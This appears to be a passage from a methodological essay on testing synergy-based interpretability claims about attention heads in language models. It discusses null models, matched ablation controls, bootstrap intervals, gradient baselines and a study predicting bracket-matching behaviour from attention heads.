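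A ratio of 14 also requires that the targeted heads differ from the controls in no other way that affects accuracy. If larger outputs from the targeted heads raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, the ratio drops to 3.5 and the final probability to 91%.

The starting odds matter just as much when researchers test heads one by one. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 heads are needed for arithmetic. A test with the same error rates would flag 14 of those 20 heads and 49 of the other 980, so only 22% of the flagged heads would be needed. If a high score triples the odds that a head is needed, testing only high-scoring heads raises this share to about 46%. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, calls for methods that control false alarms when researchers screen thousands of neurons. It also notes that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation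 is complete, minimal or generalisable.

Multiplying the two results into one importance score could also give very different heads the same score. A head at the 90th percentile for synergy whose removal lowers accuracy by 1 point would get $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. A head at the 10th percentile whose removal lowers accuracy by 9 points would also get $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$, even though the first head may be idle and the second is probably essential.

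### A combined test

Researchers should check the score before starting the ablation. Riedl and Rosas recommend comparing synergy in time series with a block-shuffled null model. To make one, a researcher cuts each head's recording into stretches of consecutive tokens and shuffles the stretches. Shuffling keeps most of the smoothness within each head's recording but breaks its relation to other heads, so any synergy that remains can't come from cooperation between heads.

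This check matters especially for the minimum-mutual-information rule. Riedl and Rosas point out that the rule can assign redundancy to uncorrelated sources and, in ΦID, synergy as well. For example, if two unrelated heads have output lengths that each correlate at 0.9 from one token to the next, each head gives 1.20 bits about its own next state and none about the other's, but the rule assigns the pair 2.40 bits of $\text{Syn} \to \text{Syn}$ information.

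The error occurs because the rule compares amounts of information and ignores what the information is about. Each head gives 1.20 bits about the pair's joint next state, so the rule counts 1.20 bits as shared, even though the heads predict different things. This makes four atoms negative, and an inflated $\text{Syn} \to \text{Syn}$ value helps offset them. More data wouldn't correct this. A head could therefore rank as synergistic just because its activity changes slowly. Subtracting its average synergy in the shuffled recordings would remove most of that effect.

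The researcher then uses one set of questions to fix the ranking and the number of heads to remove. Removing that many heads at random should lower accuracy noticeably without ruining the model. The researcher tests accuracy on different questions, then on a second reasoning task that played no part in these choices. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they left their ten scoring questions out of the accuracy test. Including them would probably have changed the result very little, but keeping the sets apart takes no extra work.

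Fixing the choices in advance matters because each extra attempt is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose two kinds of damage are equally harmful, and a researcher keeps adding questions, checks for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result. With the usual 5% threshold at every check, the researcher will report a difference about 14% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes anytime-valid uncertainty estimates, which remain correct however often a researcher looks at the results but give wider intervals for any given number of questions.

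The controls should match the targeted heads in layer and in norm (the average length of a head's output vector). For each targeted head, the researcher can list the untargeted heads in the same layer with the most similar norms and draw one at random. Repeating the draw gives many control sets, as long as each layer has enough untargeted heads left. A second ablation method, such as replacing outputs with their means, is also worth running. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* cites a 2024 study by Miller and colleagues which found that measures of how well a circuit explains a model are sensitive to the ablation method.

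Matching targeted heads with control heads always leaves some properties unmatched. *Position* (2026), which audits ten interpretability studies, argues that researchers who make causal claims must disclose their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data can answer the causal question. Here the main assumption would be that, apart from synergy, the targeted and control heads don't differ in anything that affects accuracy. Stating this assumption lets other researchers look for a property that violates it, such as how smoothly the heads' activity changes.

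Researchers should publish the whole accuracy curve for each order of removal. In their summary table, Zhang and colleagues give all five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, a tick for showing the ablation trend, but a tick doesn't show whether two curves are 2 points apart or 30.

A paired bootstrap can put a 95% interval around the gap between two curves. The researcher draws as many questions as the test contains, at random and with repeats, keeping each question's results under every kind of damage together, and recalculates the gap. After several thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps forms the interval. This method needs no new model runs, and it accounts for neighbouring points on the curve sharing questions.

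However, the bootstrap treats the ranking as fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on unstable point estimates can create unjustified confidence in what a model does internally. Researchers can check the ranking by rescoring the heads on several new samples of questions and repeating the ablation with each resulting ranking.

### Does synergy add anything to simpler measures?

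Even a ranking that passes the matched test may be no better at finding important heads than measures that are easier to compute. The most demanding competitor is a gradient-based measure of importance. For a head whose output is the vector $o_i$, it is

$$G_i = \left| o_i \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \right|$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction loss on a correct solution. The gradient $\partial L / \partial o_i$ describes how the loss responds to a small change in the head's output. Multiplying it by the whole output estimates what would happen if the output disappeared. One run through the model and one run backwards give the estimate for every head at once. The estimate can be poor if the loss doesn't change in proportion to the output, but unlike a synergy score, it concerns the right answer.

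A regression can then test whether synergy helps to predict the accuracy lost from removing a set of heads $i$:

$$\text{loss}_i = \text{layers}_i + \beta_1 \log(\text{norm}_i) + \beta_2\,\text{smoothness}_i + \beta_3 G_i + \beta_4 S_i + \text{error}$$

Here $\text{layers}_i$ is the effect of the layers the heads come from, $S_i$ is the average synergy score, and the other measures are also averages over the set. Sets are more practical than single heads, because removing one head may lower accuracy by less than half a point, which would take thousands of questions to measure. A researcher could build 300 sets that have the same number of heads from each layer but vary widely in average synergy, fit the equation to 250 of them, and predict the losses for the other 50.

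If the simpler measures explain 40% of the variation in the held-out losses and adding synergy raises this to 41%, synergy is of little use for finding important heads. An increase to 60% would be a strong reason to compute it. A small increase wouldn't prove that synergy is irrelevant to how the model works. The gradient can pick up a head's importance whatever its cause, so it might already reflect any importance due to synergy.

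The final report should state the score and the intervention result separately. For example, it might say that a set of heads averages the 94th percentile for synergy within its layers, and that removing it lowers accuracy by 6 points more than removing matched controls, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10 points. Joshi and colleagues did something similar in their pilot study of interpretability papers. When a paper used several methods, they judged each claim against the method that directly supported it.

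### Prediction without a cause

A score can also be useful even if it doesn't identify anything the model depends on. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used attention patterns to predict how small transformers would treat unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 models to judge strings of brackets. In training, every string was either properly nested, such as (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get all of them right by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets.

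Strings such as )( show which rule a model learned. A model that counts brackets accepts this string because it has as many opening brackets as closing ones, while a model that checks nesting rejects it. All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they differed widely on strings like this one.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguished positions in familiar strings where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones from positions where they hadn't. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. Of all the models that did so, 68% had such a head.

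They also compared the head with a simple baseline, much as a synergy score should be compared with layer number. The baseline used only the models' training settings: the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table gives the probability that each predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, where 0.5 is chance:

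| Predictor | New models with familiar settings | New models with an unseen setting |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings made the best predictions until the researchers held out every model with a certain combination of layers and weight decay. The accuracy of those predictions then fell almost to chance, while the attention measures kept much of their predictive power. Layer number might similarly predict accuracy loss well within one family of models and fail in another, so a fair comparison with synergy has to include a family not used to fit the predictions.

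Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads caused the behaviour that the heads predicted. They removed any attention pattern by making every head in a model attend equally to all earlier tokens. Some heads had consistently attended more to positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation. Sign-matching heads had switched their preference depending on how the string ended. These heads indicated that a model had learned the nesting rule, but models with them followed the rule more after the ablation.

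This reversal appeared when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When they instead classified heads on the familiar strings, as they had for their main predictions, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting behaviour. A quarter of the sign-matching heads found on familiar strings changed their behaviour on the unfamiliar ones, so the heads that suppressed the rule weren't exactly the same group as the heads used to predict it.

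In a second, simpler example of this separation, Li and colleagues trained 79 models to turn statements into questions. In 59 of them, a head attended to the main auxiliary verb, such as "does", and these models were more likely to apply the correct grammatical rule to unfamiliar sentences. Ablating the heads changed how often the models applied the rule by an average of +0.2 or −0.7 percentage points, depending on the method, and neither change was statistically significant. This result fits the four-outcome table's category of a high score with a small loss.

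Li and colleagues conclude that a negative ablation result is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism, because the model may have backup mechanisms. Their results with brackets give this some support. The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects correlated at only 0.24. An accuracy test on one kind of problem may therefore not reveal what a model needs for another, so the combined test includes a second task.

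The sign-matching heads also fall outside the four-outcome table, because removing them improves the behaviour. Researchers should report such gains separately instead of counting them as small losses.

For synergy, a comparable prediction would be that models with a more pronounced synergistic core tend to perform better on new kinds of problems, even if removing the core's heads does little harm. Testing this would require many models but no ablation. The models in these experiments were tiny, with at most 19 million parameters, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be harder to apply to larger ones.

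### Which result has the last word?

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that ablation and selective training confirm what their scores suggested, that the synergistic core is "a primary driver of model performance and generalisation". But their interventions changed heads and experts, not synergy itself, so the results can't separate the effect of synergy from that of other properties of those components. Calling the core "primary" also compares it with the rest of the model, but in the models where they scored attention heads, they didn't damage the MLPs, which hold a large share of the parameters.

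Zhang and colleagues are more cautious, claiming functional importance but not that they know the algorithm. They go further in suggesting that computation related to abstraction can be "partially localized" to the middle layers, but they base this on the representation tests as well as the ablations.

Riedl and Rosas start from a different question: what should count as emergence? They call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. This definition doesn't involve perturbation. But in their guidelines for scoring the parts of a language model, they tell researchers to "add ablation for causal claims", and they warn that synergy in observations isn't the same as synergy under intervention. They treat the parts of a decomposition as a description of behaviour, and recommend supporting claims about mechanism with ablation or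 a comparison of models that allow increasingly complex interactions.

The synergy scores don't quite meet the main criterion for emergence, because their target is two heads' next output lengths rather than the answer. They better fit the test for emergence capacity, which uses a pair's joint next state as its target. That test checks whether a system could contain any emergent variable, so a model could pass it without using synergy to solve a problem.

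They also use "localization" in a weaker sense, to mean finding where the synergy is. On their scale of evidence, the synergistic core reaches the localization grade before any ablation. The ablation result counts as causal identification and the training result as control, while prediction still rests on conjectures. The scale ranks evidence by kind, not quality, so an ablation without layer-matched controls gets the same grade as one with them.

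Riedl and Rosas suggest intervening on synergy more directly by changing a design choice that affects it. According to their guidelines, sending each token through more experts increases synergy, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, increases redundancy. Researchers could vary such a choice at random and test whether accuracy rises and falls with synergy. This experiment would need its own controls, because these choices also have other effects. For example, using more experts per token requires more computation.

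Li and colleagues treat prediction as the deciding criterion. They compare their approach to instrumentalism, the view in philosophy of science that theories are meant to predict observations, whether or not the entities in them are real. On this view, a head that predicts a model's behaviour is useful even if removing it changes nothing.

These positions concern different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. Comparison with null models can establish whether heads have unusual synergy, and predictions on new models can establish whether synergy forecasts behaviour. Matched ablation tests whether a model needs the heads. If a well-powered ablation test finds no accuracy loss, a high score can't overrule that result, but it can justify looking for backups.

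None of these tests can show that the heads carry out a particular step of reasoning. To show that, researchers need a hypothesis about what the heads compute and an intervention with a specific expected result. For example, if some heads supply the second number in a sum, copying their outputs from a run on 7 + 5 into a run on 7 + 3 should make the model answer 12. Zeroing them could only show that the model no longer answers 10.
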